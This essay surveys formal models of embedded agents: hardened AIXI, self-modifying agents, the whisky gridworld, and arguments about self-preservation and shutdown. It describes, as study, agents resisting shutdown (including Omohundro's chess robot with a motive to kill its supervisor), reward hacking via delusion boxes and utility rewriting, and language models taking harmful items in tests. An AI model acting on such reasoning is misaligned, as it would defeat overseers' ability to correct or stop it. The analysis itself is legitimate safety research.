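Let $e$ be the percepts that the agent has received. Wyeth defines a second sequence of actions, $a^*(e)$, which contains the actions AIXI would have chosen:

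$$a^*(e)_t=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}\big(a^*(e)_{<t}\,e_{<t}\big)$$

The agent starts with the action AIXI would have taken at the first step, before any percept. It pairs this action with the percept that actually followed and works out AIXI's second action, and so on up to the present. Each recomputed choice uses only the percepts available at that step, so hindsight does not affect it. The new agent then acts as AIXI would after this reconstructed history:

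$$\pi_{\text{off}}(a_{<t}e_{<t})=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}\big(a^*(e)_{<t}\,e_{<t}\big)$$

The actions $a_{<t}$ that the robot carried out appear on the left but not on the right, so the agent ignores them. If the recomputed choice was to raise the right arm and the camera showed the left arm rising, the agent has to explain the mismatch as a fact about the world. Wyeth now calls this agent hardened AIXI, after the hardening of electronics against radiation, and credits the idea to both Hutter and himself.

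Recomputation requires the agent to repeat every earlier decision before making a new one, which at step 1,000 takes roughly 1,000 times as much computing. But it doesn't make the agent any more uncomputable than AIXI. A program whose guesses eventually settle on actions close to AIXI's best can settle the first action, then the second, and so on.

Ignoring the actions that were carried out may seem to waste information, but Wyeth restores it by assuming that the robot can see itself act. He thinks people may work in much the same way. We receive our own actions as percepts when we hear the words we say or see our hands pick things up. It is less clear whether we also store the decisions behind those actions, and he suspects we reconstruct them afterwards. He admits that this argument is far from rigorous.

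### The theorem

Let $f$ describe the interference. It gives the probability that the robot carries out action $a'_t$ when the agent chooses $a_t$, and this probability may also depend on earlier percepts and on the actions carried out so far. For any environment $\mu$, define a new environment $\mu_f$ that receives the chosen actions, corrupts them according to $f$, and then passes them on to $\mu$:

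$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a'_{<i}a_i,\,e_{<i})$$

The sum covers every series of actions that the robot might carry out. Wyeth proves that the corrupted hardened agent in $\mu$ and an ordinary, uncorrupted AIXI in $\mu_f$ receive each possible series of percepts with the same probability. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two agents also have the same value:

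$$V^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}=V^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

where $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the policy that results when $f$ corrupts the choices of the hardened agent.

To prove this, we first find the probability of a series of percepts for the hardened agent by adding up the probabilities of all the series of actions that could have produced it. The agent's choices depend only on the percepts, so they are $a^*(e)$ in every term of this sum. Putting these choices into the definition of $\mu_f$ gives the same sum. This step fails for standard AIXI because its later choices depend on which earlier actions the robot carried out, and so can differ from one term to the next.

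The proof works for any deterministic policy, including one that always chooses left. The theorem states that interference with an agent's actions is no worse for the agent than an environment with awkward controls. AIXI is good at learning such environments, but it has no guarantee against traps in them, so the hardened agent has none either.

### A magnet that swaps left and right

A robot on a track chooses left or right at each step. It has learned that moving right earns a reward of 1 and moving left earns 0, and its camera shows which way it moves. An engineer sticks a magnet on the processor, in the camera's view. The magnet reverses every choice before the processor stores it.

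Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses. In $N$ the magnet makes no difference, and in $R$ it swaps left and right. If $R$ takes 3 more bits to describe than $N$, the odds are eight to one in favour of $N$. Choosing right then has an expected reward of 8/9 and choosing left 1/9, so both versions of AIXI choose right. But the magnet does swap the directions, so the robot moves left and earns 0.

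Standard AIXI finds "left" in its history, followed by a movement to the left. $N$ predicted this, but $R$ predicted that "left" would move the robot to the right, so $R$ loses all its weight. AIXI is now certain that the magnet does nothing, although the magnet has just reversed its choice. AIXI chooses right again, moves left again, and never corrects this mistake.

Hardened AIXI works out that it chose right. $N$ predicted a movement to the right, so this time $N$ loses all its weight. The agent then chooses left, which the magnet turns into right, and earns 1. Over 100 steps with the magnet attached, standard AIXI earns 0 and hardened AIXI earns 99. As the theorem requires, an uncorrupted AIXI on a track with swapped controls would also earn 99, because it too would need one step to learn that the controls are swapped.

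Wyeth studies a third agent, a "self-reflective" AIXI, that behaves differently from both. It uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions together with its percepts. It chooses only the present action and relies on predictions for the later ones, much like the Self-AIXI of Catt and colleagues. If the magnet is already attached, the agent chooses right because it wants to move right, but it moves left. Wyeth considers this choice fairly reasonable, since a decision theory should identify the action we want if we are in control. But the agent learns that robots with magnets go left, so it has a reason to avoid the magnet before it is attached.

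The table shows how each agent behaves once it has had experience with two kinds of magnet.

| Agent | Magnet that swaps left and right | Magnet that always sends the robot left |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIXI | Earns 0, sees no reason to avoid the magnet | Earns 0, sees no reason to avoid the magnet |
| Hardened AIXI | Earns 1 by choosing left | Earns 0, avoids the magnet |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Earns 0, avoids the magnet | Earns 0, avoids the magnet |

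The second magnet is more like an anvil, since no choice can compensate for it, and both alternatives to standard AIXI act sensibly when faced with it. Self-reflective AIXI does so without an extra rule. By Kusum's result, it can learn how rewards depend on actions even when something else has picked the actions.

However, self-reflective AIXI can distrust itself without good reason. In an example from a researcher known as Diffractor, an agent on an island wants to reach a better one and swims very well. Once in the water, it could swim or let itself sink. Staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, so the agent jumps only if it thinks it is at least 50% likely to choose to swim. An agent that starts with less confidence stays on the beach and never discovers that it would have swum. Hardened AIXI doesn't have this problem, because it assumes that it will choose well and considers only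 whether something will interfere. Wyeth tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI does nearly as well as possible if it trusts itself enough, but he has since marked the theorem as broken.

### The same difference in ordinary learning programs

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found a similar division among standard reinforcement learning algorithms. One of them, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. These estimates should satisfy

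$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum assumes that the agent will carry out its best action in the next state. If something replaces that action, the algorithm learns from the replacement, but the formula doesn't change. Langlois and Everitt prove that if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, Q-learning converges to the estimates that would be correct without any interference.

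In one experiment, an agent has to reach a goal on a small grid and can pick up a bottle of whisky on the way. The whisky brings a small reward, but afterwards random actions often replace the agent's own, which makes the goal harder to reach. After 100 million training steps, Q-learning headed for the whisky, and so did a variant of the related algorithm Sarsa that plans with the actions it would choose. A second Sarsa variant, which plans with the actions the agent actually carries out, avoided the whisky, as did an evolutionary method that compares whole policies by their total reward.

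Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky too if it observed its actions before the interference and treated drunkenness as part of the world. Hardened AIXI makes the same change, but it has to calculate the original action because it cannot observe it. Langlois and Everitt add that this remedy works only if the interference depends on the action the agent chose, rather than on its whole policy. When an engineer compresses the agent's program to fit a smaller chip, for example, the interference depends on the whole policy.

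### From harmless tampering to the anvil

In Wyeth's argument about the anvil, engineers let the robot learn about the outside world before it has powerful limbs, and they tamper with its processor in ways that do no lasting harm. The robot sees that its visible actions no longer match its recomputed choices, and that the mismatches follow the laws of physics. For example, a magnet near one part of the processor affects the left arm, and heat near another part slows everything down. Environments of the form $\mu_f$ gain weight if $\mu$ describes the physics of the world and $f$ describes the physics of the processor. Such an $f$ adds little length to the program, because $\mu$ already contains the laws it needs. In these environments, crushing the processor permanently corrupts the robot's actions, perhaps with a reward of 0 forever, so the robot leaves the anvil alone.

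The agent believes only that the processor can interfere with its choices, never that the processor produces them, but this is enough to make it protect the processor. Unlike standard AIXI in a supervised childhood, hardened AIXI can also learn about the hardware that makes its choices, as long as percepts keep arriving while the engineers tamper with it.

Wyeth thinks this agent would avoid Christiano's existential despair, in which an agent concludes that physics always determines its actions and that its choices have no effect. While nobody interferes, the hypothesis that visible actions match recomputed choices predicts every action perfectly. A purely physical hypothesis has to predict what AIXI will do, which no program can do reliably. If it gives each visible action a probability of 0.99, it loses about 0.0145 bits per step, so even a head start of 10,000 bits, the figure in Christiano's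 example, would be gone after about 690,000 steps. During tampering, the recomputed choices no longer match the visible actions, and the physical hypothesis does better. The agent therefore judges correctly whether it is in control. As before, this reply is weaker for a computable approximation of AIXI.

The rest of the argument depends on several assumptions, including that the robot can see what it does. If the camera never shows the arm, the robot can't detect a swapped movement unless it changes the reward or something else the robot perceives. Wyeth assumes that the robot can determine every action exactly from its percepts.

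The interference must also be computable, or $\mu_f$ will not be in AIXI's hypothesis class. Random bit flips meet this condition if a program can compute their probabilities. But if a second AIXI operated the electrodes, no hypothesis in the class could describe its actions.

The recomputation also has to be exact, so the agent needs a fixed rule for choosing between two equally good actions. If it tossed a coin each time, the recomputed choice would differ from the original half the time, and the agent would see interference where there was none. The stored percepts must be correct as well. In the dialogue on LessWrong Wiki, Bensinger objects that nothing can reduce AIXI's confidence that damage to its body will leave its memories intact. Recomputation does not answer this objection, because it lets the agent doubt only its record of actions. Suppose radiation erases the magnet from a stored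 camera image. Hardened AIXI then finds a reversed movement with no magnet in view and concludes that movements sometimes reverse by themselves.

Finally, the harmless tampering has to happen before the agent meets a real danger. As long as nobody interferes, the recomputed actions are identical to the real ones, so hardened AIXI behaves like standard AIXI. A robot that finds an anvil before anyone has touched its processor will drop it under the same conditions as a robot running standard AIXI. Wyeth's later work does not change this. He has suggested that noticing that computers exist may not be enough for the agent to work out that it is part of the universe, and that it has to see its own performance suffer.

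Even if all these conditions hold, the last step extrapolates from small faults to total destruction. As with the disabled output port, a hypothesis that makes an exception for total destruction probably takes more bits to specify, but the theorem does not show this. Wyeth relies on the general idea that any theory we can state briefly has a reasonable weight in AIXI's prior. Fox's *Anvil Problem*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, cautiously reports the claim that such a redefinition may patch the problem in practice. Wyeth expects a real robot to need other safeguards as well.

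### Approximations and upgrades in computing power

No real machine can calculate $a^*$ exactly, and Wyeth says his argument is well supported only for a very good approximation of AIXI. He adds that an approximation improves as it gets more computing power. If it then recalculates its past actions, it will find better ones than those it took, and it may mistake its own earlier errors for interference. Wyeth suggests it might conclude that more computing power reduces interference, and so try to get more computing power. He could not prove this, because the approximations might not converge in a stable way.

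An example shows why the answer is uncertain. Suppose a robot runs for a week on one chip and then receives a second. Using both chips, it recomputes that week's actions and gets different results for 10 per cent of them. It concludes that something interfered with those actions and that the interference stopped when the second chip arrived. It therefore has a reason to guard the second chip, but no reason to want a third, because it sees no interference left to remove.

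Now suppose the engineers remove the second chip after another week. The robot uses its one remaining chip to recompute its choices for both weeks. The first week looks normal, but in the second week something seems to have kept replacing its choices with ones that earned more reward. The robot now has a reason to want the chip back, because the chip seems to improve its actions. In both cases the robot reaches a useful conclusion about the chip through a false account of its own past. It would have the same reason to want a fault that happened to earn more reward.

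One reader of Wyeth's proposal argued that an approximation can predict the effects of losing computing power much more easily than the effects of gaining it. A robot can simulate a weaker version of itself, but it cannot work out what a version ten times as capable would do, let alone what that version would do after further upgrades. It could at best extrapolate from past improvements. Wyeth agreed that increases may be harder to understand and called the question open. It is also unclear how reflective AIXI, which can include itself in its hypotheses, would treat repeated self-improvement, because it still assumes unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this assumption a serious limitation.

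Since then, Wyeth has given up hope that the theory of AIXI can deal directly with limits on computing. He had considered a design in which an AIXI sends a few bits of advice to a weaker program that does the ordinary reasoning, but decided that the AIXI would be too powerful for the design to be informative. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or scratch paper, so its definition cannot explain why a limited agent should value them. Wyeth still thinks studying AIXI's approximations may lead to progress on this problem.

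## Agents that can rewrite their own code

Action corruption replaces an agent's actions without changing the program that chooses them, but other acts change the program itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The damage to the rover is accidental, but both machines follow a different policy afterward.

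To evaluate such an act, an agent has to predict what its changed program will do. Everitt and colleagues make this explicit by splitting each action into two parts. One part affects the world, and the other names the policy that will choose the next action. In another version, the agent instead names a new utility function, which is a rule that scores each history (for AIXI, the score is the latest reward), and then follows the best policy under that rule. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in either version, because a policy covers every possible history and so already includes the agent's response to anything it might learn.

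### Code that the environment can overwrite

In "Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents" (2011), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that could rewrite their own code. The environment could read the code but not change it. Such an agent was mortal in a new sense, because it could turn itself into a program that no longer pursued its goal. It would still receive percepts but would no longer respond to them competently.

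*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) also lets the environment rewrite the agent's code. The environment stores the code, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. At each step, the agent outputs an action and proposed code for the next step. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run. When the agent plans, it works out what the returned code would do, whereas AIXI assumes that it will always choose the best action itself.

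The agent also has a delusion box, a device that lets it alter its inputs however it likes before it receives them. A reinforcement learner can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If $\bar r$ is the reward it expects per step without the box, it will start using the box once it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box being real, if not sooner. For a robot that expects to earn 0.8 per step without the box, this threshold is about 83 per cent.

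From then on, the robot gets its reward whether or not it does anything useful, and it can lose the reward only by losing the code that programs the box. Ring and Orseau argue that it will behave like a survival agent, which has a utility of 1 while its code is intact and 0 otherwise. They show this for a simple case in which the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton", a program that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original code is running, so the agent has the same utility function as the survival agent.

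A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it predicts its next input correctly, has a similar reason to protect its code. It can use the box to feed itself an easy pattern, and would lose these easy points if the simpleton replaced it. But while the box is on, the agent cannot see threats to its code. To live longer, it has to look at the world and accept some prediction errors.

A goal-seeking agent scores only once, when it reaches its goal, and prefers to do so early. Depending on the goal, it might pursue it in the real world, or find a safe place and use the box to produce the observations that count as success. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Because the agent cannot score again, its utility function gives it no reason to protect its code after it reaches the goal.

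A knowledge-seeking agent seeks inputs that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It learns little from inputs it has written itself, so it does not use the delusion box consistently. It protects its code because it needs the code to choose informative actions, but unlike the survival agent, it gains nothing from intact code alone. Ring and Orseau conclude that this type of agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it is the only one that does what its designer intended.

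The evidence for these claims is fairly informal. Ring and Orseau call most of their results statements and arguments rather than theorems and proofs, and several of them concern an agent that already knows its environment. An agent that still has to learn its environment could lose its code before finding out what overwrites it. A cautious learner can also stop learning too soon. In one of their examples, the environment deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the danger later disappears.

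Even in this model, no accident can reach the outside computer that runs the code. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) removed this protection too. They first let the agent and the environment share storage, then had the environment carry out all the agent's calculations. Wyeth and Hutter discuss this final, extreme model.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues return to an agent that only it can modify, and ask how it should score the results. The value of an action after a history $h$ has the usual form

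$$Q(h a_t)=\mathbb E_{e_t}\big[u(h a_t e_t)+\gamma\,V^{\pi}(h a_t e_t)\big]$$

where $u$ is the utility function, $\pi$ is the policy that makes the later choices, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. If the action changes the agent, the formula could use either the old or the new utility function, and either the old or the new policy. A hedonistic agent uses the new utility function. An ignorant agent uses the old utility function and the old policy. A realistic agent uses the old utility function but predicts its later actions with the new policy.

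Suppose a robot with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$ earns a reward of 0.8 at every step, which is worth $0.8/(1-0.9)=8$ in total. It can carry on as before. It can drop an anvil on its processor, which brings a reward of 1 now but damages its program so that it earns nothing afterward. Or it can earn 0.8 now and rewrite its utility function so that every situation scores 1. The robot would then have no reason to work, so it would earn no more reward.

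| Agent | Carry on | Drop the anvil | Rewrite the utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 8.2 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8.2 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Each number is calculated on the assumption that the robot makes no further changes to itself. The hedonistic robot rewrites its utility function, the ignorant robot drops the anvil, and the realistic robot continues as before.

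The hedonistic robot scores the future with a rule that gives every step a 1, for a total of 10, which no other plan can beat. More generally, a policy that always chooses such a utility function is optimal for a hedonistic agent (Theorem 14). Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and, instead of a move, types a command that sets its utility to 1 for ever. Its utility then no longer depends on chess. It might act only to survive, so that nobody can change the setting back, or it might be indifferent to being switched off. The delusion box has a similar effect, but it changes the evidence the agent receives rather than its utility function.

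By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives the same value to any two policies that take the same actions in the world and differ only in how they modify the agent. In the table, it values rewriting its utility function exactly as much as carrying on. It is indifferent to damaging itself, so an extra 0.2 of reward is enough to make it drop the anvil.

This is another form of the anvil fault. The ignorant robot gets the 8.2 by adding a reward of 1 now to 0.9 times the 8 that its present policy would earn later, although that policy won't be running. Everitt and colleagues say that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense. Interpreting missing probability as death doesn't help, because a robot with a damaged program still receives percepts. An ignorant agent can avoid the anvil if its model of the world predicts low rewards after the drop whatever the agent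 does, as environment $D$ does for AIXI, but it can't avoid an action because of the bad choices it would itself make afterwards.

Knowing about the damage is not enough to correct this. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could have a correct model of self-modification and still use the ignorant value function. Suppose the robot gives probability $p$ to the anvil damaging its program, and expects to carry on as normal otherwise. The realistic value of dropping the anvil is then

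$$1+0.9\times 8\,(1-p)=8.2-7.2\,p$$

which is less than 8 as soon as $p$ exceeds about 3 per cent. The ignorant value is 8.2 even if $p$ is 1.

### What the realistic agent has to know

Theorem 16 gives the positive result: if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, whatever percepts arrive. The agent would not adopt a policy that did worse after some percept, because every percept has a positive probability in this model, so keeping the old policy would have a higher expected value. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. That is also true of ignorant agents, so it gives a designer no guarantee.

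The theorem permits useful changes, such as one that makes the program faster without making its choices worse. This is an advantage over a utility function that punishes all self-modification. But the realistic agent can also remove features that its designer wanted. Exploration usually lowers expected utility under the agent's current beliefs, so the agent may modify itself to stop exploring. If its designer meant its utility function to change as it learned more about people's wishes, it may stop that learning too.

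Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows from the start what each modification will do, which a robot with an anvil may not know. A commenter on *Failures of an embodied AIXI* argued, like the specialist who answered Bensinger, that any agent has this problem if it starts without detailed knowledge of its world. Such an agent can succeed only if self-modification is hard enough that it won't accidentally make itself useless before it learns to protect itself.

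The comment was about a game in which a robot sometimes does best by destroying its own program. A second robot inspects the first robot's code and brings it a valuable item only if that code is the smallest possible program that never acts. A robot that refuses every harmful-looking rewrite therefore never gets the item. Theorem 16 does not cover this game, because the theorem assumes that percepts never depend on which program the agent has become.

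An agent can use proof to check a change before making it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that the new version will raise its expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a similar agent and find that it is hard to decide how much the agent should trust a successor that also relies on proofs. If the rules for reasoning about successors are too strong, they become inconsistent, and the agent may approve changes that are obviously bad. If they are too weak, the agent can't approve changes that are obviously good. The difficulty arises because a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

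### Whisky and gold

Langlois and Everitt's whisky experiment was a smaller version of a self-modification test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In that test, an agent moves one cell at a time around a small grid and loses 1 point per step. Reaching the gold earns 50 points and ends the episode. Drinking a flask of whisky on the way earns 5 points but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so that it moves at random most of the time. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

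An agent that walks around the flask takes six steps and earns 44 points. The direct route takes four steps, so an agent that drank the whisky and still walked straight to the gold would earn $50+5-4=51$. Drinking therefore raises the score only if the agent reaches the gold within ten steps, which is unlikely when nine moves in ten are random.

Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a deep learning system based on Q-learning, for a million steps, and it learned to drink the whisky. When they replaced its Q-learning rule with the Sarsa rule, it learned to avoid the whisky. They left out a third algorithm, A2C, because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to change.

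The difference comes from how the two rules estimate the value of being drunk. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best next action, so it values the whisky as if the agent could then walk straight to the gold, which it will hardly ever manage. Telling the agent that it is drunk doesn't correct this, because the estimates for drunken states use the same assumption. Sarsa's estimate falls because it uses the agent's actual next action, which is usually random when the agent is drunk.

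Q-learning thus makes the ignorant agent's mistake, even though the grid resets after each episode and the agent can get drunk and stumble about many times. A small change in the rule can prevent this. A standard feature of Rainbow adds up the rewards of several actual steps before relying on an estimate. With three such steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so Leike and colleagues had to switch the feature off to reproduce the mistake.

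They explained the result by the difference between off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which learn about the best policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt later showed that this distinction does not correctly separate the algorithms, because an on-policy variant of Sarsa headed for the whisky in their experiment. The behaviour depends on whether an algorithm values the future by the actions it intends or by the actions that will happen, which is also the difference between ignorant and realistic agents. But when an algorithm plans with the actual actions, the equations that define the best policy do not always have a solution.

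### Later tests with language models

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gave the whisky test to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions called the whisky an "item" worth 5 points and did not mention that it would make 90 per cent of later actions random. With fixed instructions, both models took the item in every episode of the final round and scored about 1 point. These scores probably overstate the harm to an agent that can react, because each model had to plan all its moves in advance.

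Other agents in the experiment could review their past episodes and rewrite their own instructions. After one round of three episodes, they walked around the item and scored 44, even when their only feedback was the reward and nothing warned them that an action had been dangerous. So the models' first mistake came from ordinary ignorance, which a little experience corrected. But the item changed only their actions, leaving the model and its written instructions intact for the next episode. An anvil dropped on the only processor would destroy both.

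Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, report that four language models nearly solved the same task, but the test seems not to have worked as intended for at least one of them. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.87, although an agent that avoids the whisky can earn at most 44. It must have drunk the whisky in many episodes, and it could hardly have scored so well if most of its moves had then been random. A roughly even mix of 51s and 44s would give about that average. The whisky most likely had no effect on the model, because a language model, like A2C, has no exploration rate of this kind.

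Agents did destroy themselves on a different grid, Leike and colleagues' island test. A robot that is not waterproof has to reach a goal without entering the water, where it breaks and the episode ends. Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models on this task by reinforcement learning, and models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They seemed to mistake the water for the goal, and the rewards reinforced the mistake. The robot lost 1 point per step, so walking into the water after two steps lost 2 points, while wandering for the full 50 steps lost 50. This resembles the theorem of Martin and colleagues about agents whose rewards are all negative. Here, however, a better policy existed, because reaching the goal earned about 45 points. The smaller models did not learn this policy, but a model with 14 billion parameters learned it in one of three training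 runs.

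## Self-preservation as repair and as hazard

To avoid the anvil, an agent needs a model in which it can be destroyed and a way of valuing the future that treats destruction as a loss. Most of the agents that destroy themselves in the preceding examples lack one of these. Some lack the model. If AIXI believes Dai's hypothesis $E$, it expects its actions to keep reaching the arm after the processor is gone. Others can predict the damage but don't treat it as a loss. A robot whose rewards are all negative gets more total reward if it is destroyed, and an ignorant agent credits itself with rewards that its damaged program will never earn.

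An agent doesn't need a separate wish to live to have a reason to protect itself. Suppose a robot has 100 steps left, earns a reward of 0.2 at each, and values all of them equally. Its future is worth 20 if it keeps running and 0 if an anvil crushes its processor.

If a supervisor switches the robot off for good, that also costs it 20. The robot will give up as much as 20 in reward for certain protection against either event. A precaution that costs $c$ and lowers the chance of the loss from $p$ to $q$ is worthwhile when

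$$20\,(p-q)>c$$

Say there is a 30 per cent chance that an anvil will fall on the robot, and the robot can lower this to 5 per cent by moving to another bench, at a loss of 1. The move prevents an average loss of 5, so the robot moves. Now let the 30 per cent be the chance that the supervisor will switch it off, which the robot can also lower to 5 per cent at a loss of 1. The formula gives the same answer. A repair that makes the robot protect its processor also gives it a reason to prevent its shutdown, unless its goal distinguishes shutdown from accidental damage.

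The two events can still lead to different losses, because a supervisor can switch the robot back on. If the robot then resumes with all its remaining steps, it loses nothing, but if it has to finish by a fixed date, it loses 2 from a pause of ten steps. Unlike an anvil, a supervisor may also try again after meeting resistance.

### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalized this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several tendencies, including one towards self-protection. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

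Omohundro's example is a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he reasons that the robot will play no more chess once someone has turned it off or destroyed it, so any action that allows this is very bad by the standard of its own goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he takes the case further. If the robot expects its supervisor to keep trying to unplug it, it has a motive to kill the supervisor, because a goal that counts only chess gives it no reason to avoid murder. Omohundro considered the basic logic simple. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalls that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends, while some audience members stood up, red in the face, to object.

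The argument depends on the robot's future reward being positive. With rewards of −0.8 per step, the robot would accept a loss of up to 80 to have someone switch it off. Martin and colleagues showed that an agent seeks death when its rewards are on this kind of scale. The argument is also weaker when little time remains. With two steps left at 0.2 each, the robot would lose only 0.4 by being shut down, so almost no precaution is worth taking.

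Short tasks therefore make a robot easier to stop. But as Tyler points out in *Stopping Superintelligence*, an agent whose goal ignores everything after a certain date has no reason to prevent harm that appears later. It might, for example, leave behind waste that becomes dangerous only after that date.

The argument also fails when a successor would serve the goal equally well, but this depends on the goal. AIXI counts only its own rewards, so a successor's rewards are worth nothing to it and it still loses 20 by being shut down. A chess robot's goal might instead be for good games to be won, no matter which machine wins them. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that its replacement will play as well as it does, and expects no chess otherwise. The replacement's future is then worth 19, so shutdown loses only 1. If a faithful replacement would earn 0.3 per step, the expected total is 28.5,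 more than the 20 the robot expects if it keeps running, and it should ask its supervisor to replace it.

Omohundro agrees that losing one copy matters less when many are running, but he expects each system to keep protecting itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. In the example, the robot's doubt about its successor is the missing 5 per cent. This doubt gives the robot a reason to survive, but a weak one if it has good evidence that its successor is committed to the goal.

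A robot that accepts replacement is not necessarily easier to control. Tyler describes a supervisor who switches off a machine and then faces an army of its helpers and subcontractors, still working on the original task. A robot that has delegated its work in this way can accept being switched off because the work will continue, but for the same reason switching it off does not help the supervisor.

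### What if the goals are random?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that survival and a few other means would help with most goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it as part of his argument that superintelligent machines would probably be disastrous for humanity. Gallow tests the claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. He represents her desires as a randomly chosen function that gives every possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds she likes better. He then asks which actions her desires would probably favour. He concludes that nobody should consider her more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival.

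In the simplest case, Sia can stay on or shut down, and each choice leads to a single world. For every set of desires that rates the first world higher, another set swaps the two values and rates the second higher. If the two sets in each such pair are equally likely, Sia is as likely to shut down as to stay on.

Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because trying would take time and might fail. Similarly, survival is worth 20 to the robot with 100 steps left, but an attempt to prevent shutdown that succeeds one time in ten is worth at most 2.

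Even with random desires, Gallow finds three biases. Sia tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her desires, and choices that give her more choices later on. (Philosophers dispute the bias towards preserving desires: *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require it.)

The bias towards later choices suggests a reply to Gallow. Suppose that if Sia stays on, she can later choose among $m$ worlds, whereas shutting down leads to only one. Chance rates all of these worlds independently and in the same way. She shuts down only if the shutdown world happens to be the best of all $m+1$, so the probability that she stays on is

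$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

This is 50 per cent with one later world and 90 per cent with nine. Gallow warns that a preference for more choices is not a preference for survival, although the two can overlap in particular decisions. They seem to overlap in the off-switch case, since a machine that is off chooses nothing, but the calculation treats shutdown as a single world. The world continues after Sia stops, and if she can influence how it continues before then, shutting down offers her many worlds too.

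Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a related result for trained agents, which Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the best performance in the situations it met in training. In a new situation, one action shuts the agent down and others lead to states it can keep returning to. Any reward function that favours shutdown can be changed by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of these repeatable states. After the swap, shutdown is no longer the best choice for an agent that cares enough about the distant future. Each additional repeatable state allows another swap, so the functions that favour shutdown become a small minority.

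Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal probability. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. He argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, so training constrains what they do in new cases.

This objection also weakens Gallow's result, because his even odds rely on random desires. Gallow grants the randomness for the sake of argument and acknowledges that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to perform that task. The better reply to him is therefore limited to agents that developers train to complete tasks. Such an agent usually has to be running to complete its task, so Omohundro's argument about it doesn't require a claim about all possible goals. More precisely, the philosopher Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably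 act to stop its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed.

One of the six conditions is that the agent has no intrinsic preference about whether it interferes with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about people's wishes would not meet this condition once they had asked it to shut down. In his view, the argument from instrumental convergence needs assumptions about everything an agent values and how strongly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about strength, arguing that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its rivals, since it may place some value on the people who live in them.

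Suppose our robot's goal subtracts 25 from its score whenever it acts against its supervisor's wishes. With 100 steps left, shutdown lowers its score by only 20, so it accepts. With 1,000 steps left, shutdown lowers its score by 200, and the same penalty is too small to keep it from resisting. An agent that gives people's wishes a fixed weight may therefore accept shutdown during short tasks and resist it during long ones.

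### Is a dualistic agent safer?

An agent that doesn't know a switch can stop it has no reason to guard the switch. A designer might therefore prefer to leave the anvil problem unsolved and keep anvils away from the robot. If AIXI is certain of $E$, this works as far as the processor is concerned, because AIXI wouldn't give up anything to keep the processor running.

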